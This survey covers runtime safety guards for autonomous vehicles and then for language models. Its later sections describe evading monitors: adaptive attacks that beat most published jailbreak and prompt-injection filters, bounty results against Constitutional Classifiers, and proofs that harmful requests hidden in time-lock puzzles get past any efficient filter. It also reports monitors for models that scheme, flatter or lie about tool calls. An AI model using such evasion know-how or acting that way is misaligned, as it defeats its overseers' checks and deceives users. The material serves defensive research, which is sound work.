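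During a long normal period, however, the score becomes tiny. If drift began after 1,000 normal inputs, the test would typically need about 460 more inputs to bring the score back to 1. The usual solution, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The lifetime limit on false alarms then no longer holds, but the average number of inputs before a false alarm is still at least as large as the threshold. With a threshold of one million and ten frames a second, false alarms would be at least about 28 hours apart on average, and the test would take at most about 70 inputs on average to detect the drift.

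These limits hold without full independence, as long as the chance of a flag in normal operation never exceeds 1.03%, whatever happened on earlier inputs. Bursts of flags from similar frames break this condition. The 1.03% is only an estimate from 8,000 images, so engineers would have to allow for a somewhat higher rate, which makes the test slower.

The test can also miss drift that is weaker than expected, because the score tends to shrink if fewer than about 5% of inputs are flagged. Sateesan and Dushku tried TERMon on 15 kinds of image corruption at their greatest strength. It flagged 15.3% of foggy images, enough for the test to work, but under 2.3% of images for ten of the other corruptions.

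## Contracts on actions and the switch to a fallback

A guard can check whether a model's action is safe without examining how the model chose it. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such systems, opens with this rescue. The system needed no information about the pilot, so it would have worked the same way if a neural network had been flying and had misread an image.

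A contract on actions is also easier to check than a contract on labels, because a guard can measure the distance to an obstacle and calculate whether the car can still stop. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes similar contracts for robots controlled by language models. These contracts include conditions that must always hold, others that apply to particular actions, and others that halt the robot.

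### Taking over in time

The guard has to intervene before the vehicle breaks a rule. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can avoid breaking one for ever. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. If the brakes can slow a car at a rate $a$ and an obstacle is at distance $d$, the car's speed $v$ must satisfy

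$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}$$

With $a = 5$ metres per second squared and $d = 40$ metres, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. If a guard waits until the car is at this limit and then takes a tenth of a second to react, the car travels two metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second. The guard must therefore switch a little earlier.

For more complicated vehicles, engineers often can't compute the safe set in advance. The guard can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. This requires less preparation, but noise and errors in the model of the vehicle's motion affect the result more as the manoeuvre gets longer.

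### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the system. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches control to a simpler, verified controller when the state approaches the edge of the safe set. The safety argument covers only the monitor, the switching rule and the simple controller.

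Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put both controllers in isolated domains on one chip. The neural network runs on Linux in the untrusted domain. The trusted domain operates the motors, reads the sensors that the monitor needs, and runs the monitor and the simple controller. An attacker who takes over the Linux domain can therefore send bad commands to the monitor but not directly to the motors.

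The first test was a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Its state $x$ consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The team calculated a matrix $P$ such that the simple controller can bring the pendulum back upright from any state with $x^{\top}Px < 1$. The monitor switches to the simple controller when $x^{\top}Px$ reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the controllers from alternating rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, the simple controller stabilized it, and the network resumed control.

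The pendulum's guarantee is incomplete because the monitor checks only the current state, and one bad command might make the next state unrecoverable. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor should check the predicted next state. They left this out because the problem never occurred in their experiments and there was little time to spare. Sending the state to the network and getting a command back took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

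In the second test, a rover drove through a 20-metre corridor course. The monitor used LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and divided the space near obstacles into three zones. It limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone, and stopped it in the inner zone. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyberattack, the team doubled the network's commands, which raised the rover's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it finished the course without an emergency stop. The test shows that the switch can work, but there were too few runs to measure how often it fails, and none of the tests used adversarial images.

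*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller beforehand. At each step, the main controller proposes a command and the backup controller adds further commands that should bring the vehicle to safety. A decision module simulates the sequence. If the vehicle stays safe at every step and indefinitely afterwards, the module stores the sequence and executes its first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the module executes the next command from the last stored sequence. The vehicle therefore always has a sequence that has been checked as safe, whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with one and the checks are correct.

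In one test, neural networks flew 15 simulated F-16s across a circle at the same time. Two aircraft collided without the decision module, but all 15 stayed 1,500 feet apart with it. The checks depended on an accurate model of how the aircraft move and on knowing their positions.

### A bound that holds whatever the model proposes

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when such a guarantee holds for every possible model, including one an attacker controls. Before each decision, the guard computes a set $\hat A$ of permitted actions. The vehicle executes the model's proposal if it is in $\hat A$ and switches to the fallback otherwise. Let $A(x)$ be the set of actions that are safe in the true state $x$, meaning that they break no rule and leave the fallback usable.

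An unsafe proposal can be executed only if $\hat A$ contains an unsafe action. The worst possible model proposes such an action whenever there is one, so

$$\max_{\text{models}} P(\text{the vehicle executes an unsafe proposal}) = P\big(\hat A \not\subseteq A(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the model. The proof even lets the model use the true state, the sensor noise and the permitted set when choosing its proposal. An adversarial image can therefore turn a good driving model into the worst possible one without raising the bound, as long as the image doesn't also corrupt the guard's own data. If $\bar\alpha_t$ limits the probability of an unsound set at decision $t$, then over $T$ decisions

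$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\alpha_t + \eta$$

The term $\eta$ comes from the engineers' design-time certificate, which must show that safe proposals and the fallback together keep the vehicle within the rules, except with probability $\eta$.

The model must also be unable to bypass the guard. If the guard skipped its check whenever the model reported high confidence, a hostile model could bypass it by reporting high confidence.

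The remaining assumption is that the permitted set is sound as a whole, so that $\bar\alpha_t$ covers the chance of even one unsafe action in it. Many guards satisfy only a weaker condition. They test each proposal separately, for example with a simulation that contains random errors, and wrongly admit an unsafe proposal 5% of the time. If a planner submits ten unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that the guard admits at least one is

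$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If a guard has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe proposal and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of fifty is 92%. The risk changes if the errors are related. For ten proposals, it stays at 5% if the guard always errs on all of them together, but rises to 50% if it never errs on two at once. Even a planner that isn't hostile can raise the risk this way, because planners routinely try again after a rejection.

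Wan and colleagues avoid the problem by making the state estimate the only source of statistical error. The guard computes a set $C$ of states that the vehicle might be in, then permits only actions that are safe in all of them:

$$\hat A = \bigcap_{x\in C} A(x)$$

Suppose the guard's sensor places the obstacle between 36 and 44 metres away. The guard then uses 36 metres, which gives a maximum speed of 19 metres per second with the same brakes as before. It rejects 25 metres per second no matter how many times the planner proposes it. The guard makes a dangerous error only if the obstacle is closer than 36 metres, and the number of proposals doesn't affect that. If $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state falls outside $C$ at any point during the trip, the bound becomes $\Gamma + \eta$.

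$\Gamma$ covers the whole trip, which matters because small chances of error add up. If a guard makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error, the sum shows that its chance of at least one error in an hour of driving is at most 3.6%. Hobbs and colleagues cite a standard for commercial aviation of one failure in a billion flight hours. To meet that standard by the same sum, the guard would need an error rate of about 3 in 100 trillion per decision. Engineers can't establish a rate that low by testing, so they would need firm physical limits on the sensor error.

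If the assumptions hold, engineers can retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument. A worse model then causes more fallbacks, but the bound on violations stays the same. The original Simplex guarantee is the special case in which the model makes one proposal at a time and the monitor has the exact state.

### Situations that look alike to the guard

The bound is useful only if the guard can keep $\bar\alpha$ small while still allowing the actions the vehicle needs. Wan and colleagues prove that the guard cannot do both when two situations require different actions but produce nearly the same data.

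Suppose that driving on at 80 kilometres per hour is safe on an empty road but not when there is an obstacle ahead. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the guard refuses this action on the empty road, and $\bar\alpha$ the probability that its permitted set is unsound when the obstacle is there. The total variation distance $\delta$ measures how distinguishable the situations are. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event in the guard's data, from 0 for identical data to 1 for data that never overlap. The three quantities must satisfy

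$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

If $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, then $\bar\alpha$ is at least 0.90. The guard lets the vehicle continue at least 95% of the time when the road is empty. The probability of any decision based on its data changes by at most 5 percentage points when the obstacle is there, so the guard still lets the vehicle continue at least 90% of the time. To lower the chance of this error to 5% with the same data, the guard would have to refuse at least 90% of the time on an empty road. The inequality holds for every rule that uses the same data, so a better algorithm can't avoid this trade-off.

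An attacker can create this ambiguity. If somebody shapes or covers an obstacle so that the guard's sensor returns the same data as for an empty road, $\delta$ is close to 0. The same happens if somebody alters a stop sign to look like an 80 speed limit sign and the guard gets the traffic rules from the same camera as the model. The model may then propose to drive through the junction, and the guard will permit it.

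The theorem still leaves three ways to operate safely. Engineers can exclude the dangerous situation by design, for example by fencing off the vehicle's track. The vehicle can take an action that is safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the disguise fails. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over.

### Independent sensors

Another sensor can help distinguish the two situations. If a crafted pattern hides an obstacle from the camera but not from LiDAR, the LiDAR readings will usually differ between an empty road and a blocked one, and $\delta$ may be close to 1. The added sensor has to measure something the attacker hasn't disguised. LiDAR measures distance, so it helps little with an altered speed limit, but the guard might be able to check the limit against a map.

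The rover's monitor is independent of the camera because it uses only LiDAR. But the rover's neural network steers using the same LiDAR distances, so an attack on the LiDAR could mislead both the network and the monitor.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calculates how much redundancy a guard needs. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, and an attacker may control one of them. If the obstacle is at 10 metres, the attacker can make the first sensor read 50. If it is at 50 metres, the attacker can make the second sensor read 10. The readings are 50 and 10 in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which sensor is wrong. With a third sensor, at least two will always agree on the true distance.

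In general, if the attacker controls $q$ measurements, those left after removing any $2q$ must still determine the relevant quantity. Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a Simplex monitor to keep the system safe when the measurements have no noise. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees safety in the same way.

The paper applies this to mobile phone networks, where a learned controller relies partly on reports from phones. The monitor only has to reconstruct the part of the network's state that determines whether the network is safe. In Al-Eryani's example, this raised the number of corrupted measurements the monitor could tolerate from one to two or three, depending on the safety rule. Trusted sensors helped more, because three counters that the attacker could not influence were enough to determine the state even if all six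 other measurements were false.

Signing the measurements cryptographically does not make them trustworthy in this sense, because a phone can create real congestion and report it accurately. Likewise, a camera that photographs a fake road sign transmits an authentic image.

Perception Simplex, an earlier system for cars, uses LiDAR to check a learned obstacle detector. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), Perception Simplex's simple algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle is at least $kx + b$ high, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ 0.2 metres, the algorithm would be certain to detect an obstacle 60 centimetres high from 40 metres away, but one 40 centimetres high from only 20 metres. With the brakes in the earlier example, the maximum speed at which the car could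 stop in time would be 20 metres per second for the taller obstacle and 14 for the lower one. A still lower object might escape detection until the car was too close to stop.

Bansal and colleagues also let the guard use some of the neural network's results, which safety standards normally forbid. Their main example is lane detection, which is independent of obstacle detection in that neither uses the other's output. An error in one therefore can't spread to the other, but both may process the same camera image, so a crafted image could mislead both at once. A diagram of how the functions depend on each other would not show this risk.

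### Bounding the error of a perception network

A guard without an independent sensor can still be safe against attacks of limited size. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) assume that the attacker changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, so the true image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the one received. A verification tool computes bounds on the network's output for all images in that range, and the guard widens them by the network's known error on clean images to get a box that contains the true state. The guard permits the proposed action if it is safe for every state in the box. Otherwise, it chooses the action whose worst outcome across the box is best.

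The team tested this in simulation on an aircraft that taxied at 5 metres per second and estimated its position from images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Perturbations of up to 0.021 per pixel steered the unguarded aircraft off the runway, but with the guard it stayed on. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds per step, well within the 0.1 seconds available.

The proof requires the box to be small enough that moving the single control in one direction improves safety for every at-risk state in it. The guard has to check this condition at runtime. The computation needed to prepare the guard grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The guarantee doesn't cover stickers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, had proposed a similar combination of error bounds and safety checks, but demonstrated the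 two only separately. They computed the error bounds for a small network that classified digits as odd or even.

### Perception contracts

Real fog doesn't come with an $\varepsilon$. A perception contract instead describes how far the perceived state may differ from the true one in a listed set of conditions. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the contract as a function $M$ that assigns to each true state $x$ the set of acceptable readings. If $h(x,e)$ is the reading in environment $e$, $g$ is the controller, $f$ gives the next state and $R$ is a set of safe states, the contract requires

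$$h(x,e)\in M(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f\big(x,g(y)\big)\in R \ \text{ for every } y\in M(x)$$

for every $x$ in $R$ and every $e$ in the listed environments. For example, a contract might allow readings within 10% of the true distance to the car in front. At a true distance of 30 metres, the perception network must then report between 27 and 33, and the controller must keep the car safe whichever of those values it receives. Engineers can prove the second condition from the physics of the car. They usually have to test the first on data, because nobody has an exact description of how rain affects a neural network.

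The guarantee therefore covers only the listed environments. *Refining Perception Contracts (2023)* presents an algorithm that searches for the conditions under which an aircraft can land safely or a drone can fly through a series of gates. The algorithm can also find conditions that threaten safety, such as a low sun. A contract tested only in rain and fog gives no guarantee against an attacker's poster.

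At runtime the car has the reading but not the true state, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract. Under the 10% rule, a reading of 33 metres means that the true distance is between 30 and 36.7 metres. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of the possible states, here 30 metres. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications (2023)* similarly estimates the possible error from the perceived value so that the controller can allow for it.

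Miao and colleagues tested their method in 54 simulated driving scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with learned perception it left its lane or crashed in 45, including every scenario with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added only 2.8% to the average driving time.

In the other 12 scenarios, the true state sometimes lay outside the method's set of possible states. The team had trained another neural network to produce these sets, and on test data they contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, ten successive sets would all contain it only about 40% of the time. Not every miss causes a crash, but these sets fall far short of Wan and colleagues' theorem, which requires them to contain the true state throughout the trip.

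A contract can also fail to cover some kinds of error. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) required a pedestrian detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult simulated scenes, the detector failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In the two it missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the detector must never label a true pedestrian "statue". But a monitor in a car doesn't have the true label, so it would need another sensor or a second model to enforce that rule.

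### Attacks that force a fallback

A guard that permits only what is safe in every possible state can prevent an attacker from causing a crash, but it also lets the attacker stop the vehicle. Al-Eryani finds that an attacker who can push the system to the edge of its trigger region can force the monitor to hand over control. An attacker can do the same by perturbing normal images until an anomaly detector rejects them.

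*Too Afraid to Drive (2022)* studies physical attacks that make a self-driving car stop, perhaps permanently, or abandon a turn or lane change on its route. Its premise is that attackers can exploit the caution that designers build into driving software to prevent accidents. It cites a Waymo car that got stuck in the middle of a road without any attack, forcing other drivers to pass it in the oncoming lane. The cardboard box in Nesti and colleagues' experiment would also work as an attack, because after an emergency stop the rover waits for a human operator before moving again.

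Stopping is a good fallback for a car only where it can safely stay stopped. Mehmood and colleagues suggest steering to the side of the road first, but that may be impossible in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge. Yang and Wang warn that sudden braking on a clear motorway is itself dangerous. A single poster that triggers the guard could also stop every passing car that uses it, and each stop would increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

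A milder fallback reduces the damage. Yang and Wang suggest slowing down and leaving a larger gap to the car in front when the situation is less critical, or switching to a simple backup system that can keep driving. In Bansal and colleagues' design, the guard sends the violated limits to the driving software, requests a new plan, and stops the car only if that plan also fails the check. This helps when the software can find a way around the supposed obstacle, but not when the attacker has made the whole road look blocked.

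A guard also needs a rule for returning control from the backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep the backup controller in charge until a specified condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the system is back in the safe set. One brief attack can cause a long interruption in a latched system. An attacker has to continue the attack to keep interrupting an unlatched one, but the car may alternate between braking and accelerating, which is unpleasant for passengers and wears out parts.

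A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can circle, which Hobbs and colleagues give as a safe fallback. Mehmood and colleagues note that circling allows time for a human to intervene. But circling uses fuel. If an aircraft has enough fuel to circle for 40 minutes, an attacker can use it all by forcing ten four-minute circles. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel among the safety constraints in a spacecraft example, and an aircraft's contract needs a fuel constraint too. The guard would then have to make the aircraft stop circling while it still had enough fuel to reach another runway, and the aircraft would need a way to land there that didn't depend on the camera under attack.

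## Guards around language models and agents

Most attacks on language models arrive as text. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads, to try to make it act against its user's interests. Most guards against both are classifiers that read the prompt, the answer or both together. With agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools, a guard can also check each action before it happens.

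### Meaning instead of distance

Proofs and tests for image guards usually fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and text has no good equivalent. The number of changed words is a poor measure because deleting "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning, while translating the instruction preserves the meaning even though every word changes. A certificate that covered any three changed words would not protect against a paraphrase that changed more.

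Classifiers can also learn the vocabulary of harmful prompts instead of their meaning. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard accepted only 77% of them, and Llama Guard 3 accepted 95%. But in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught only about 5% of 105 harmful requests that a model had answered. Training it on more harmful examples raised this to 99%, but it then rejected 38% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples reduced those rejections to 1.3%, with recall at about 90%, but false alarms on another set of harmless prompts had risen from 1.6% to 30%.

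The meaning of a request doesn't always determine whether it is harmful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of breaking into a computer system, which can be a crime or a commissioned security test depending on who does it and with what authorisation. If a criminal and a tester send identical text, a guard that checks only the text can't distinguish them, just as a vehicle's guard can't distinguish two situations that produce the same sensor data.

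### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that Anthropic built mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" lists permitted kinds of content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes prompts and answers of each kind, and other programs translate them, reword them and combine them with known jailbreaks. Two classifiers learn from these examples and a stock of harmless text.

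The input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. The output classifier estimates, after every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the complete answer will be harmful. If $z(t_{1:\tau})$ is its raw score after $\tau$ tokens and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the estimate after $T'$ tokens is the highest so far:

$$p_{T'} = \max_{\tau\le T'}\ \sigma\big(z(t_{1:\tau})\big)$$

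The guard stops the answer when the estimate crosses a threshold. The maximum suits this use because a single alarm ends the answer, so a false alarm in the middle does as much damage as one at the end. Training on the maximum from the start is unstable, so training begins with separate scores for each token and gradually shifts to the maximum.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. None of the strategies in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One appeared to, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

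The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test shows only what a very strict guard can withstand. Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version, with a constitution for chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals, but the human testers had not attacked this version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

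Universal jailbreaks matter because a dangerous project needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the attacker will get detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step project only 0.6% of the time. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because a strategy that works on one question will probably work on the next.

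### Reading the answer in context

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the separate classifiers with answers that looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This classifier took 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the system runs checks that need less compute first.

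In the final design, the cheap check is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the activations that the guarded model produces anyway while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the score is high enough, the exchange classifier also reads the conversation, and the guard decides on

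$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses a little computing time instead of causing a refusal. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar arrangement where small classifiers choose what a slower reasoning model examines.

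Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that answers more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
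| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute, as Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run the model. The drop in refusals is smaller than it looks in Anthropic's summary, which compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% in the same comparison as the final system, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

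The evidence that the final system is more robust than the first is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per attempt, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between tests.

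Testers in a bounty programme may not be the strongest attackers. They found no universal jailbreak for the probe-free cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker only needed to see whether the guard blocked each input.

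### Safeguards on models released in 2026

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, falls back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 when its classifiers flag a request in a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology. According to SecurityWeek, at least 95% of sessions never triggered the fallback, and a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI and others also produced no universal jailbreak.

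Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied that its classifiers run separately, so getting past the model's refusals does not switch them off (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). After another reported bypass, the company trained an improved classifier, though it described the bypass as a borderline case involving routine defensive work that other models could also do (Anthropic, 2026).

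Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", and set a wider one for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Its biology classifier was very broad at launch, and Anthropic later rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on the company's own draft scale, so that finding does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

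Safeguards seem to be getting harder to break. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time UK AISI needed to break some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though the institute still broke the safeguards of every system it tested.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most:

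| Kind of defence | Examples tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

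The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also relies on a hidden check, and the attacks got past it in every case. The benchmarks differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also report that combining several filters did not solve the problem, although filters can stop unsophisticated attacks.

Most image detectors had also failed once attackers adapted to them. But image attacks are mostly automatic, because gradient descent works well on pixels. It is unreliable on text, and people are still better than automated methods at finding attacks there. In one comparison on selected scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A text guard that survives an automated attack has therefore passed a weaker test than an image guard that survives a good gradient attack.

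The tests also gave attackers advantages they may lack in practice. The automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, while a public service may reveal only that it blocked a request. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power. A real operator can also suspend an account after repeated alarms. These differences slow an attacker down, but the UK AISI result shows that hiding the score is not enough to stop one, and human participants also succeeded with limited feedback.

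Nasr and colleagues also measured success differently from Anthropic. They counted each scenario in which an attack worked, whereas Anthropic's bounty programmes were looking for one strategy that extracted detailed answers to many questions. Constitutional Classifiers were not among the twelve defences, so a 90% success rate against other filters does not estimate how often attacks would succeed against them.

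Some developers hope that combining very different kinds of detectors will make them harder to fool. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) found that an adaptive attack reduced one prompt-injection detector's catches from 19 out of 20 to none. In a separate test, an attack designed to evade a different detector got all 20 inputs past it, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. This shows that the other detectors add coverage when an attack targets only one, but the test didn't measure how the set would perform against an attack on all of them.

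### Adding OOD scores to a guard model

A guard model trained on known kinds of misconduct may miss new ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own guards on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about the results of a tool call, and then tested whether the guards could recognise these failures.

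The team added an OOD score to the guard's score:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

One version of $S_{\text{OOD}}$ was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's activations from those of safe training conversations. Another was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The team set $\lambda$ as high as possible without losing recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, so they needed no examples of the new failures.

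At a false-alarm rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations, the results with a guard of 9 billion parameters were:

| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
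| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's headline rise, from 39% to 45%, is in an average that includes the familiar conversations in the first row. Over the seven new failures alone, recall rose from 31% to 38% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both scores. The gain is still useful, since in another family of models the smallest guard with OOD scores matched or beat a guard about 20 times its size that didn't use the scores.

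Perplexity does not reliably detect dishonesty about tool calls because only a few words in such a conversation are unusual, and they have little effect on the average.

The OOD score also flagged harmless inputs that were merely unfamiliar. On safe conversations translated into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none, but with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's data cut this to 7.6%. Developers can easily fix the problem once they know about it, but until then, speakers of a language they hadn't considered would be blocked. The same risk applies to the method in *Trust The Typical* (2026), which learns only from acceptable prompts and treats any large departure from them as a possible threat.

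### Prompts that no efficient filter can catch

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that there are language models that no efficient prompt filter can make safe. The filter may train on real data and on the model's answers to its queries, but it can't see the model's weights and must accept nearly all innocent prompts. Gluch and Goldwasser, two of the paper's authors, also proved that detection can be impossible for some generative tasks.

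The main proof uses time-lock puzzles. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that cannot be shortened. Innocent prompts vary randomly in their wording, and that variation can carry a hidden message. The proof hides a harmful request in a puzzle and the puzzle in the wording. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter $F$ can't tell these prompts $G'$ from innocent prompts $G$:

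$$P_{x\sim G'}\big(F \text{ accepts } x\big) \approx P_{x\sim G}\big(F \text{ accepts } x\big)$$

If the filter accepts 99% of innocent prompts, it therefore also accepts about 99% of the harmful ones. Other versions of the theorem change the assumptions:

| The filter reads | Its computing limit | Cryptographic assumption | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less time than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | None |
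| Prompts | Any polynomial time | One-way functions exist | Attacker and model share a secret key |
| Prompts | Any polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists | The model has a public key, which the filter may know |
| Prompts and answers | Polynomial time, possibly more than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | The filter has no direct way to measure harm |

Ball and colleagues show that filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them can also fail whenever their edits are of a kind that some watermark, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, can survive.

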